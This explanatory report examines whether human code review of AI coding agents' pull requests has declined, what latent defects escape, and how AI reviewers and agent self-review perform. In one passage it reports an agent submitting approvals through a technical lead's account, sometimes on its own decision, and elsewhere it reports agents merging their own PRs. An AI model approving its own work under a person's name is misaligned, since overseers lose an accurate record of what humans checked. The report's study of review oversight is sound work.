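# Measuring latent defects in agent-written code that humans no longer review

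## What is a latent defect, and what does review do about it?

A latent defect is a mistake in a program that nobody has yet noticed, either in the code or through a failure it caused. Programmers have long relied on tests and code review to limit these defects. In code review, a colleague reads a change before it enters a shared codebase and either approves it or asks for corrections. The practice goes back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976.

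A growing share of code changes now comes from coding agents, AI systems that take a task, edit a project's files, run its tests and submit the result. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. People do not read code eight times faster than they did in 2024, so some agent-written code enters products without anyone reading it closely, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for weeks or years before it causes a problem.

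### From task to production

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores each change as a commit. To change the main version, a developer proposes one or more commits in a pull request (PR), which others can inspect, and the change enters the project when someone merges the PR. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an agent that takes a task from a person, opens a PR, pushes its changes and requests a review. The person can comment to ask for changes, or take over and edit the code by hand.

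Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, follows one change through the later steps at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software and where Manji is technical lead. Before a merge into the main version, the repository's rules required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of an automated check, which combined the project's tests with static analysis (inspecting code without running it). The pull request changed 922 lines, close to the median size, and its four commits carried markers of agent authorship. It passed the check. A script then brought it up to date with the main version, which created a new revision, so the check had to pass again and the approval had to apply to the new revision. The merge followed 0.7 minutes later. Customers get such a change when the team pushes it to a separate production branch, from which the software deploys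 automatically.

Each of these steps can stop only some mistakes. A test detects a mistake only if it runs the faulty lines and compares the outcome with a correct expectation. Static analysis finds patterns that someone has written a rule for. A reviewer can ask whether the change was the right one to make. A defect that gets past every check before the merge is an escaped defect, and it remains latent until someone notices it or its effects.

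### Mistake, defect and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. Programmers tend to call all three bugs. A fault, such as a defect that an author's mistake leaves in the code, lies dormant until some input or circumstance activates it. The system then enters a wrong state, called an error. A failure occurs only when that wrong state reaches the people or programs that rely on the system. Defect latency is the time from a defect's introduction to its discovery.

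In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced problems in AI-written commits through thousands of public repositories. One of these problems was in firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting content from websites. The coding agent Devin made a commit intended to reverse some accidental changes to a parameter named `cache`. In Devin's version, one method passed `cache` to a second method, although the first method had no variable of that name. Python does not look up a variable until it reaches the line that uses it, so the program could load and do its other work normally, but anyone who called this method would have got an error and no result. The line stayed in place for 42 days, until a maintainer removed the argument.

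Those 42 days end at the repair, and someone may have discovered the defect earlier. The maintainer's title for the repair refers to an error on import, when Python first loads the code. A missing variable inside a method doesn't cause an error at that point, so the maintainer may have found the stray argument by accident while investigating something else. The commits alone don't show whether a user ever ran into the defect.

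The other case is in librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras. While tidying a test script, GitHub Copilot replaced a plain number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined the constant. The script would crash when it reached that line. A little over three weeks later, a maintainer defined the constant as a three-second wait. The title of that fix refers to a weekly automated run, so the defect may have lasted because people had few chances to see the script crash. The defect could also have hidden others, because the script couldn't test the cameras' frame rate while it was broken.

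These cases are easy to detect because the program stops with a message naming the missing variable once the faulty line runs, and a static analyser can find the problem without running anything. (Undefined names were the most frequent correctness issue that Liu and colleagues detected, partly because tools detect them well.) A calculation that returns a plausible but wrong number produces no such message. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of an automated reviewer, describes a data type mismatch in the storage software TrueNAS that was silently wiping a cache of encryption keys at every sync. The reviewer came across it while examining a change to neighbouring code.

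### Code that fails and code that resists change

Some flaws in merged code are not defects in this sense. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says "good code" must work and must be something another engineer can understand and build on. Code can meet either requirement without the other.

A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to understand or change without being wrong in itself. Liu and colleagues give an example from ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, where Claude Code wrote a routine that loads a data file and ignores any errors. The routine works if the file is intact, but if the file is damaged, the program carries on and whoever later looks for the cause has no error message to start from. The smell may therefore let a defect elsewhere last longer, so the harm from smells is not entirely separate from the harm from defects.

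Technical debt is the extra work that developers' shortcuts cause later, when someone has to work around them. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting correctness and security issues as debt along with code smells. Their broader use has some justification, because a harmless line of code can become dangerous without being edited. In hysteria2, another project in their data, Copilot wrote a system command in a form that would let an attacker run other commands if outside input ever reached it. Outside input may not have reached it at the time. Whether the line was a latent defect or only a bad habit depended on the code other people would later write around it.

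The two harms are best measured separately, though. A failure has a date, and often an error report and a repair that researchers can trace back, but nobody files a report when a change that should have taken an hour takes a day. A team could have few failures but a codebase it can hardly modify any more, or readable code with a serious mistake in it.

### How review stops

Reviewers helped contain both harms. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance as purposes of review beyond finding defects. Finding defects may not be what reviewers do best. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier studies at Microsoft in which comments dealt mostly with style, small improvements and questions about intent, and seldom with deep logic errors. A team that gives up review could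 therefore lose less defect detection than it fears, but more shared understanding than it expects.

The software engineer Addy Osmani (*Agentic Code Review*, 2026) thinks review worked for so long because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it, which let reviewers keep pace. The author also already understood the change, and the reviewer checked that understanding. With an agent's PR, the reviewer may have to work out the purpose from the code. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

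Osmani describes organisations where agents produced PRs faster than reviewers could keep up, and PRs began to merge unread without anyone having decided to stop reviewing. Others stop deliberately. Osmani cites Kun Chen, a developer working alone who ships around 40 PRs a day and has largely given up reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and built an automated gate that checks the result. It is hard to establish from outside that nobody read a PR, because maintainers may inspect one without leaving a comment, as Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) caution in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. The amount of review measured also depends on how one classifies the person who gave the agent its task and then read the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' PRs get more independent review than human ones if that person counts as a reviewer,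 but less if they count as the author checking their own work.

A person may also approve a change after reading little or none of it. Anthropic's customers told the company that many PRs get "skims rather than deep reads". Monperrus considers this close to inevitable for agent-written code, because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes more effort than the reviewer can spare. The approval is still recorded in the same form as one that followed an hour of study. At Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main version over two weeks in October 2026, excluding automatic dependency updates, had the required approval, but 71 of them had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Some of the agent-submitted approvals passed on a decision by Manji, and in others the agent decided. Manji kept no note of which were which, so the record doesn't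 show how many of the 71 changes a person examined.

The remaining option is for another AI system to review the code, and the tools for this have developed quickly. The automated reviewer that Anthropic announced in March 2026 left approval to people. Since September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Teams can also divide review by risk. In notes on a conversation with the developers of Claude Code, the programmer Simon Willison reports that the team still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

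Monperrus wants AI review to become the norm. An independent agent would check each change, and people would step in when that agent is unsure or when the change exceeds a set risk threshold. The main objection, which Osmani also raises, is that models of the same family may share blind spots, so the reviewer could miss the author's mistakes. Monperrus's answer is to require agreement among several different models. AI reviewers do find real defects. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible before release, had it read every change. Those bugs had already been discovered, and the share could be higher or lower for defects that are still latent.

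### Losing the people who counted

Reviewers stop some defects from reaching the product, and they also help people learn that defects exist. A project's defect count includes only the defects somebody found, so if fewer people look, the count can fall while the code stays the same or gets worse.

The same effect appears in the other direction when somebody starts looking harder. Before Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on nearly every PR, 16% of PRs received substantive review comments; afterwards 54% did. That increase is not evidence that the company's code had become three times worse. Likewise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software within weeks of the start of a security programme. Those vulnerabilities were already in the software, but no count had included them.

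An invented example shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose 120 defects enter a project in one quarter, reviewers find a third of them, and 25% of the rest cause a noticed failure before the quarter ends. We can compare this with two later quarters, one in which review has stopped and nothing else has changed, and one in which review continues but the agents make half as many mistakes.

| | Defects introduced | Found in review | Noticed through failures | Total recorded | Still latent |
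|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Review stops | 120 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Agents make half as many mistakes | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The total recorded falls by half in both later quarters, so a manager who watches only that total would see the same improvement in each. Yet the quarter without review adds three times as many new latent defects as the quarter with better agents. Recording where people found each defect helps distinguish the two cases, because production failures rise from 20 to 30 when review stops and fall to 10 when the agents improve. But this works only if defects surface fairly soon. If only one escaped defect in twenty caused a noticed failure within the quarter, there would be six failures in the first case and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

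## Has human review of agent-written code declined?

Review coverage is the share of merged changes that a person other than the author examined. Researchers have measured it for agent-written code several times since 2025, with results that seem to conflict. In public projects, humans appear to have reviewed agents' pull requests more often by early 2026 than in mid-2025, though the reviewer is frequently the person who gave the agent its task. At a software company that opened its records to researchers, coverage fell sharply. Reviewers also write fewer comments per line of code than they used to, but it is harder to say whether they read less carefully.

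### Counts from public projects

The most detailed record over time comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who collected the PR histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 GitHub projects with PRs from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than 50% of merged agent PRs had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the rate for human PRs, which stayed near 14% throughout. The share of projects that merged every agent PR unreviewed also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

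Maintainers who skipped review seem to have done so selectively. In projects that merged some PRs unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, against 25% of their bug fixes. (This is only partly reassuring, because a wrong test can let later defects through.)

The trend figures pool all PRs, so busy projects influence them most. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated averages for the whole period that give each project equal weight. By that measure, 34.5% of agent PRs and 30.5% of human PRs had no human review. The human figure is twice the pooled one, presumably because many small projects have nobody available to review PRs.

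Duma and colleagues found much less human review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They examined 33,596 agent PRs from AIDev, a public dataset, all in projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). Of these PRs, 61.4% had no review of any kind on record and nearly 23% had been reviewed only by AI systems, so a person visibly took part in reviewing about 16%. Other researchers sometimes cite 61.4% as the share without human review, as *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) does, but including the PRs reviewed only by AI brings that share to about 84%.

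The dates explain some of the gap between 84% and 12%. The AIDev PRs run only to the summer of 2025, when Agarwal and colleagues also found little review. AIDev also includes unmerged PRs, and almost two-thirds of its PRs came from OpenAI's Codex.

The choice of projects also affects measured review rates. Duma and colleagues separately compared PRs in projects for which they had both agent and human PRs, and found that 69.9% of agent PRs and 69.2% of human PRs had no visible human reviewer. In these projects, 29% of agent PRs had no review of any kind, compared with about 74% in the remaining projects, based on the study's totals. Much of the low coverage therefore came from projects where agents did a lot of work and little review took place, rather than from maintainers accepting agents' changes that they would have checked if a colleague had written them.

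Samples from the summer of 2026 don't match the 12% either. According to Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of coding agents' activity on GitHub, 54.5% of 268 merged agent PRs from mid-July to mid-August had no human reviewer, up from 44.3% of 230 in May and early June. The increase may partly reflect how the index samples PRs. It takes up to 120 from each agent, however many that agent produces, and the later sample included a newcomer, ZCode, whose PRs had a human reviewer only 13.3% of the time. For most agents, it also takes just one PR per project, so a hobby project counts as much as a busy one. Review may have declined since February, but these samples are too small and too different from the earlier data to show it.

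Projects run by AI developers have higher review coverage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. Among PRs without detectable AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower among PRs with detectable AI use, but weighting contributors equally removed this gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

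Coverage was lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 PRs in a single quarter. Other people reviewed about half of these accounts' PRs in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, or about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume, not AI use, so some of the accounts may run older kinds of automation. The researchers could detect AI use only where it left a trace, so the PRs they counted as "non-AI" include an unknown amount of AI-written code.

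### Who counts as a reviewer?

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers treat the person who gave the agent its task. In an invented example, Maya asks an agent to change how a shop's website rounds prices, and the agent opens a PR through her account. An AI reviewer comments on the code. Maya tells the agent to fix a failing test, reads the new version and merges it without another person looking at the change.

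| Rule for counting a PR as reviewed | Does Maya's PR count? |
|---|---|
| A person or an AI system left a review | Yes |
| A person commented | Yes |
| A person commented on the code itself | No, Maya only gave the agent an instruction |
| A person other than the author reviewed it, and the agent is the author | Yes |
| A person other than the author reviewed it, and Maya is the author | No |

If the test had passed, Maya might have merged the PR without writing anything. Duma and colleagues would then count it as unreviewed, even if she had read every line. Their figures are best understood as the share of PRs with no visible review, which must be higher than the share that nobody read.

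In the average project studied by Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of agent PRs were like Maya's, with the person who invoked the agent as the only human participant. By comparison, only the author took part in 21.5% of human PRs. Whether agent PRs had more or less independent review than human PRs therefore depends on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or an author. Human PRs had independent review in 48.0% of cases, and agent PRs had it in 65.5% under the first rule and 25.4% under the second.

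The encouraging fall from over 50% to 12% is ambiguous in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues think that most of the improvement came from more agent PRs getting some human attention, and that a second person joined those reviews only slightly more often than before. So the fall doesn't mean that a second person now checks nearly nine in ten agent PRs.

Both ways of counting are defensible. Maya didn't write the code, so she may notice a mistake that its author would have overlooked. But she wrote the request, and if she misunderstood how the shop should round prices, she will probably approve code that makes the same error. Her colleagues also learn nothing about the change, so for purposes of review other than finding defects, an agent PR that only Maya has read is close to an unreviewed one.

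Merge records raise a similar problem. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the account that submitted a PR also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent PRs in the AIDev data, compared with 57.6% of merged human PRs (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*). They see a risk that agents write and merge code without independent oversight. That may happen, but when an agent works through a person's account, that person may have read the code before merging it, as Maya did.

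People often merge their own work, in some projects with less scrutiny than agents get. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human PRs that the same maintainers had handled in five projects, where nearly all the agent PRs came from Devin. Accounts other than the author's reviewed or commented on 89% of agent PRs and 95% of human PRs, but approved only 35% and 53%, respectively. Of the PRs without such an approval, 61% of the human ones were merged anyway, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of the agent ones. In the repository of Airbyte, a data-transfer tool, other accounts approved only 17 of 162 human PRs, but 152 were merged.

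### Coverage inside companies

Findings from public projects may not apply to companies, where managers can press staff to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized maker of business software whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged PRs within a year. The study used the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its PRs as AI-authored.

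Over this period the share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew only by half, so there were about twice as many PRs per reviewer. If the 89% also describes early 2025, the number of PRs that people reviewed more than doubled, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. For a company worried about latent defects, that ninefold rise matters more than the fall in the percentage reviewed.

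AI-labelled PRs were no less likely to get a human review than other PRs from the same author in the same month. A researcher who compared only these two kinds of PR would have found no problem, because reviewers with too much to read cut back on both. Many of the comparisons in public projects have this weakness, but it probably doesn't explain all of their results, since Agarwal and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues both found that review coverage of human PRs stayed steady over time.

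The company isn't typical. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and late in the period it began letting some PRs through with an AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline was deliberate policy. But the shift towards AI reviewers is widespread. Osmani cites a GitHub figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform now involves an agent.

The companies that build coding agents publish little comparable data. Anthropic's AI reviewer covered all proposed changes by the summer of 2026, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. At OpenAI, Codex was reviewing every internal PR by December 2025. Neither statement gives the share of changes that a person also reads. Anthropic's customer training course *AI in the PR review loop* describes a setup in which the person responsible for the affected code must still approve each PR, but Anthropic's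 own teams may work differently.

OpenAI has been more explicit about one product, for which agents now do almost all the code review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal application of about a million lines, built in five months by a team that began with three engineers. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, across roughly 1,500 merged PRs. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and agents often merge their own PRs.

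Lopopolo justifies the policy by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that it would be irresponsible in a team with low output. The argument works for mistakes that show up soon after the merge, while someone can still ask an agent for a quick repair. It is weaker for latent defects, since nobody can correct a mistake they don't know about. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know how the design of a fully agent-written system holds up over years.

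Some staff at these companies describe a broader change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he "barely" looks at raw code anymore, and a pseudonymous colleague who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where people manage agents by exception. These are individual impressions, and some of the code runs research experiments and never reaches customers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which it defined to mean that a person supervises and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the output.

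### How much do reviewers have to say?

Nobody can observe how closely thousands of people read, so researchers who want to measure the depth of review mostly count comments.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of PRs whose human review included a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Almost all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews with written comments, which are evidence that the reviewer thought about the code.

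By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of reviewed code in the AI developers' public projects had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for PRs with detectable AI use and to 46% for other PRs. Reviewers may not have reduced their effort. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The cause makes little difference to someone who later encounters a line that no one examined.

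Agent PRs usually attract less discussion than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on 50.2% of agent PRs, against 37.9% of human PRs. People also merged agent PRs faster, although the typical time to merge them rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent PRs by hand. In 79.1% of them, they saw neither changes prompted by a person's feedback nor corrections made directly by a reviewer. They found one or the other in 29 of 49 PRs from GitHub Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. This difference could reflect how people use each product more than how carefully they check its work, because people may correct the work before the agent opens a PR, which would leave no trace in the PR.

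Some evidence points the other way. Among PRs by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers who engage with an agent's PR may therefore spend more effort on it, even while more PRs pass with no comment.

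### Do reviewers relax with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the same reviewers over time to test whether people who keep seeing acceptable work from agents begin to approve it by reflex. It covers 400 people in the AIDev projects who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs and who together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

They first split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Slightly over half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving. They then sorted all the reviews by how many agent PRs the reviewer had already handled and divided them into ten groups. The approval rate was 27.9% in the least experienced group and 42.4% in the most experienced.

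The smaller rise, 6.7 points, is probably the safer estimate. The paper's description suggests that the ten groups follow the raw count of reviews. If so, the last groups contain only the most active reviewers, because the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. Those people may have been more lenient from the start.

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell by 22% between the first and last groups, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. But the median time between a PR's opening and its review grew from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think PRs waited longer in a queue and then got less active attention, although they couldn't measure reading time.

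They tested several other explanations. The typical PR did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more because they had less to check. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either. In the same projects, from January, approval of human PRs fell from 37.8% to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent PRs rose from 30.7% to 41.7% in July. This comparison covers whole groups, and only a few individuals had enough reviews to follow by date. They also fitted a statistical model to each of 343 reviewers and found that approval depended more on the number of PRs a person had reviewed than on the date. This check is fairly weak, because each person's review count rises over time and most had few reviews to fit a model to.

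The main rival explanation is that reviewers learned which agents to trust. An experienced reviewer may know what an agent does well, and all the main agents were updated during 2025, so their code could have improved. Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent and found that approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. They take this as evidence that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one agent would have raised approval only for that agent. But the comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and approval could have risen in the same way if all the agents had improved at once. Across all the repeat reviewers, only Copilot's rise was clearly greater than expected by chance.

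Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour habituation, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. But better code would produce the same pattern with no loss of care, because a reviewer who reads every line of a good PR will approve it and have less to write about. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality and that greater approval would be rational if the agents had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which looks for habituation in the wording of reviews, found the same rise in approval, but it used the same 11,429 reviews and so adds no independent support.

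To distinguish habituation from earned trust, researchers would need to know how many defects these reviewers let through in their early reviews and in their late ones. Approvals and comments don't show this.

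## What does human review catch that tests and AI reviewers miss?

Human reviewers mostly find code that works but will be hard to change later, a problem tests can't detect. They also find some bugs, although researchers disagree about whether more review leads to fewer failures after release. The best AI reviewers now find about four fifths of the bugs that people caught when reviewing public projects, but they do worse on companies' private code.

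### What reviewers found before agents

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the issues raised in 23 reviews by students and in nine reviews that Mäntylä observed at a company that makes engineering design software. The developers had quickly tested their code before review and the students had run unit tests, so reviewers mostly saw what those tests had missed.

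The company's reviewers raised 388 issues and the students 371. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's issues and 85% of the students' had no effect on what the program did. Reviewers objected to uninformative names, missing explanations, misplaced functions and unused code. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these evolvability defects, a category that includes code smells. Such defects can slow later work. In two earlier experiments that the paper cites, changes and repairs took 28% to 36% longer in the worse-structured of two systems that did the same job.

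Open-source reviewers seem to have similar priorities. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, about three-quarters of the more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two projects dealt with maintainability. Some of this work doesn't need a human reviewer. The blog post *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which tools could have accurately detected 38% of the defects.

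The remaining issues, about 20% of the company's findings or roughly nine per review, were bugs in code that its authors believed was working. Warne (2021), in *On Code Reviews*, reports finding far fewer, with an outright bug only once or twice a year, and wonders whether the reason is poor reviewing or very competent colleagues. The company's reviews covered up to 150 hours of work at a time, which probably explains some of the difference. A team that stops reviewing could therefore miss many more bugs or only a few more, depending on how large its changes are and how well their authors test them.

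### Does more review mean fewer failures?

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues looked for a link between code review and later defects in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression models to estimate how review related to defects, after allowing for factors such as the directory's size, earlier defects and number of contributors.

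Components with higher review coverage had fewer defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but coverage did not help explain defects in Qt 5.1 or ITK. Low participation was linked to defects more consistently: among components with full coverage, those with more changes approved without discussion had more defects in all three releases with enough data. McIntosh and colleagues estimate that low coverage is associated with up to two extra defects per component and low participation with up to five. These are worst-case estimates because the researchers rounded every positive fraction up to a whole defect.

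Full review coverage did not prevent defects. In Qt 5.0, 222 of the 254 components with post-release defects (87%) had been fully reviewed, but so had 90% of all components. Based on the study's totals, 18% of fully reviewed components had a defect, compared with 23% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In Qt 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%, a clear difference. In the regression models, however, coverage appeared to matter in 5.0 but not in 5.1, so the estimated effect depends on which other factors a researcher accounts for.

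*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a later version of this analysis on the Qt data and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. Leaving out all the review measures barely changed how well the models fitted. In Qt 5.0, the models explained about 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. In Qt 5.1, they explained 66% and 64%. The review measures that seemed important also changed from one release to the next. With all the releases combined, only three factors were directly linked to defects: earlier defects, the component's size and the number of occasional contributors.

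These correlations are hard to interpret because components differ in how often they change and how risky they are. In Chrome 39, directories with fewer than 10 reviews had an 18% chance of a post-release defect, while those with 36 or more had a 70% chance. Code that changes often accumulates both reviews and mistakes, so the reviews presumably didn't cause the defects. A team may also assign its most careful reviewers to its riskiest code, which would hide any benefit of careful review.

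Confounding can also exaggerate the benefit of review. If a team rushes a difficult feature, reviewers may approve it without discussion and it may have many defects, but the difficulty and the deadline could explain both. McIntosh and colleagues point to nine Qt components that had many defects and had no more than 10% of their changes reviewed. Much of that code came from an incubation area with lax review rules, but it was also new and may have been less reliable anyway.

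The replication weakens the claim that review prevents failures, but it doesn't show that review is useless. If poor review let defects into an earlier release, adjusting for those defects attributes some of the harm from poor review to the component's history. There was also little unreviewed code to study, because Chrome required review of every change and 98% of commits in Qt 5.0 had a review on record. Data from these projects can help compare more and less thorough review, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when a team stops reviewing.

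### How many known bugs do AI reviewers find?

Researchers can test an AI reviewer more directly by giving it an old change that contains a known bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 of these review tasks from 98 public projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the merge, and people found the others afterwards. The AI reviewer could explore the project as it stood at the time but wasn't told that the change contained a bug. It succeeded if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug.

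In the public projects, the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, so it missed about a fifth of them. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that they had let through. These figures don't show that it is better than a human reviewer overall, because the benchmark is built so that the original reviewers would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

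The best AI reviewer score for both groups together rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. But performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company's code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. The models may also have seen some of the public projects' later fixes during training, which wasn't possible for the private code. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on bugs that involved distant parts of the code, and they sometimes missed bugs because the PR description was misleading. A human reviewer who knows the project might do better in these cases, but Yang and colleagues didn't test people on them.

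*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower scores on 174 bugs from public Python projects. The best systems found about a third of the bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The systems other than Gemini Code Assist used older models in simpler set-ups, in which a model read the change and, in half the systems, criticised and revised its own review. The higher scores on CRBugBench are probably due largely to newer models that could search the whole project, although the bugs were different too. AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, so a team that chose a product by asking its developers whether the comments were helpful could have been satisfied with a tool that missed more than nine in ten of these bugs.

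Merge rates are even weaker evidence of whether AI reviewers find defects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared PRs from the AIDev dataset that had received comments but no formal decision. People merged 127 of the 281 PRs with comments only from automated reviewers (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 with comments only from people (68.4%). The paper concludes that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people.

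But a merge shows that a maintainer wanted the change, not that the reviewer found its defects. A reviewer who finds a serious problem may stop a merge, so good reviewing could lower the merge rate. PRs without any human comments may be ones nobody was interested in. The automated reviewers couldn't approve anything, and some were security scanners, which don't review a change as a whole. A larger share of the PRs they reviewed was also still open. Leaving out open PRs narrows the gap slightly, to merge rates of 56% and 76%.

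Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for much of the difference. In 60% of the abandoned PRs that only automated reviewers had seen, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords associated with important problems. They didn't analyze merged PRs the same way, so the comments on those may have been just as noisy.

### Do agents catch their own mistakes?

Having the agent that wrote the code look for its own mistakes is cheaper than using a separate reviewer. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 212 pairs of PRs from 35 public projects. The first PR in each pair introduced a defect that got past the project's checks, and the second repaired it, typically about three months later. In one pair, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognised virtual environments, which keep a project's installed packages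 separate. The new code looked for a standard marker file that environments made with the conda package manager didn't have, so Pytest began collecting tests from people's installed packages.

The researchers gave each agent the first PR's task, without mentioning the defect, and ran two sets of tests on its work. One set checked whether the agent had completed the task, and the other checked for the defect that people had found later. On average, the 11 models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. The second figure ranged from 6.1% for Qwen3.5-27B to 24.5% for Claude Opus 5.

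These scores are low partly because the weaker models often failed the original task. When agents did complete it, they avoided the later defect about a quarter of the time. They did worse when the defect silently produced a wrong result than when it caused an error message. Agents mainly struggled to notice the defects. When Patel and colleagues described the defects to five of the models, the models repaired 91.2% of them.

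Patel and colleagues also had three models review and correct their finished work, using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex.

| Model | Completed task and avoided defect | The same, after self-review | Completed task | The same, after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 36% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 24% | 84% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 18% | 60% | 57% |

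Self-review helped all three models avoid the later defect, but they also broke some working code. Patel and colleagues report these gains in their detailed results, although they write in their introduction that review tools didn't help. Asking the agent at the start to think about unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 32% with little loss elsewhere, but it lowered Sonnet's to 14%.

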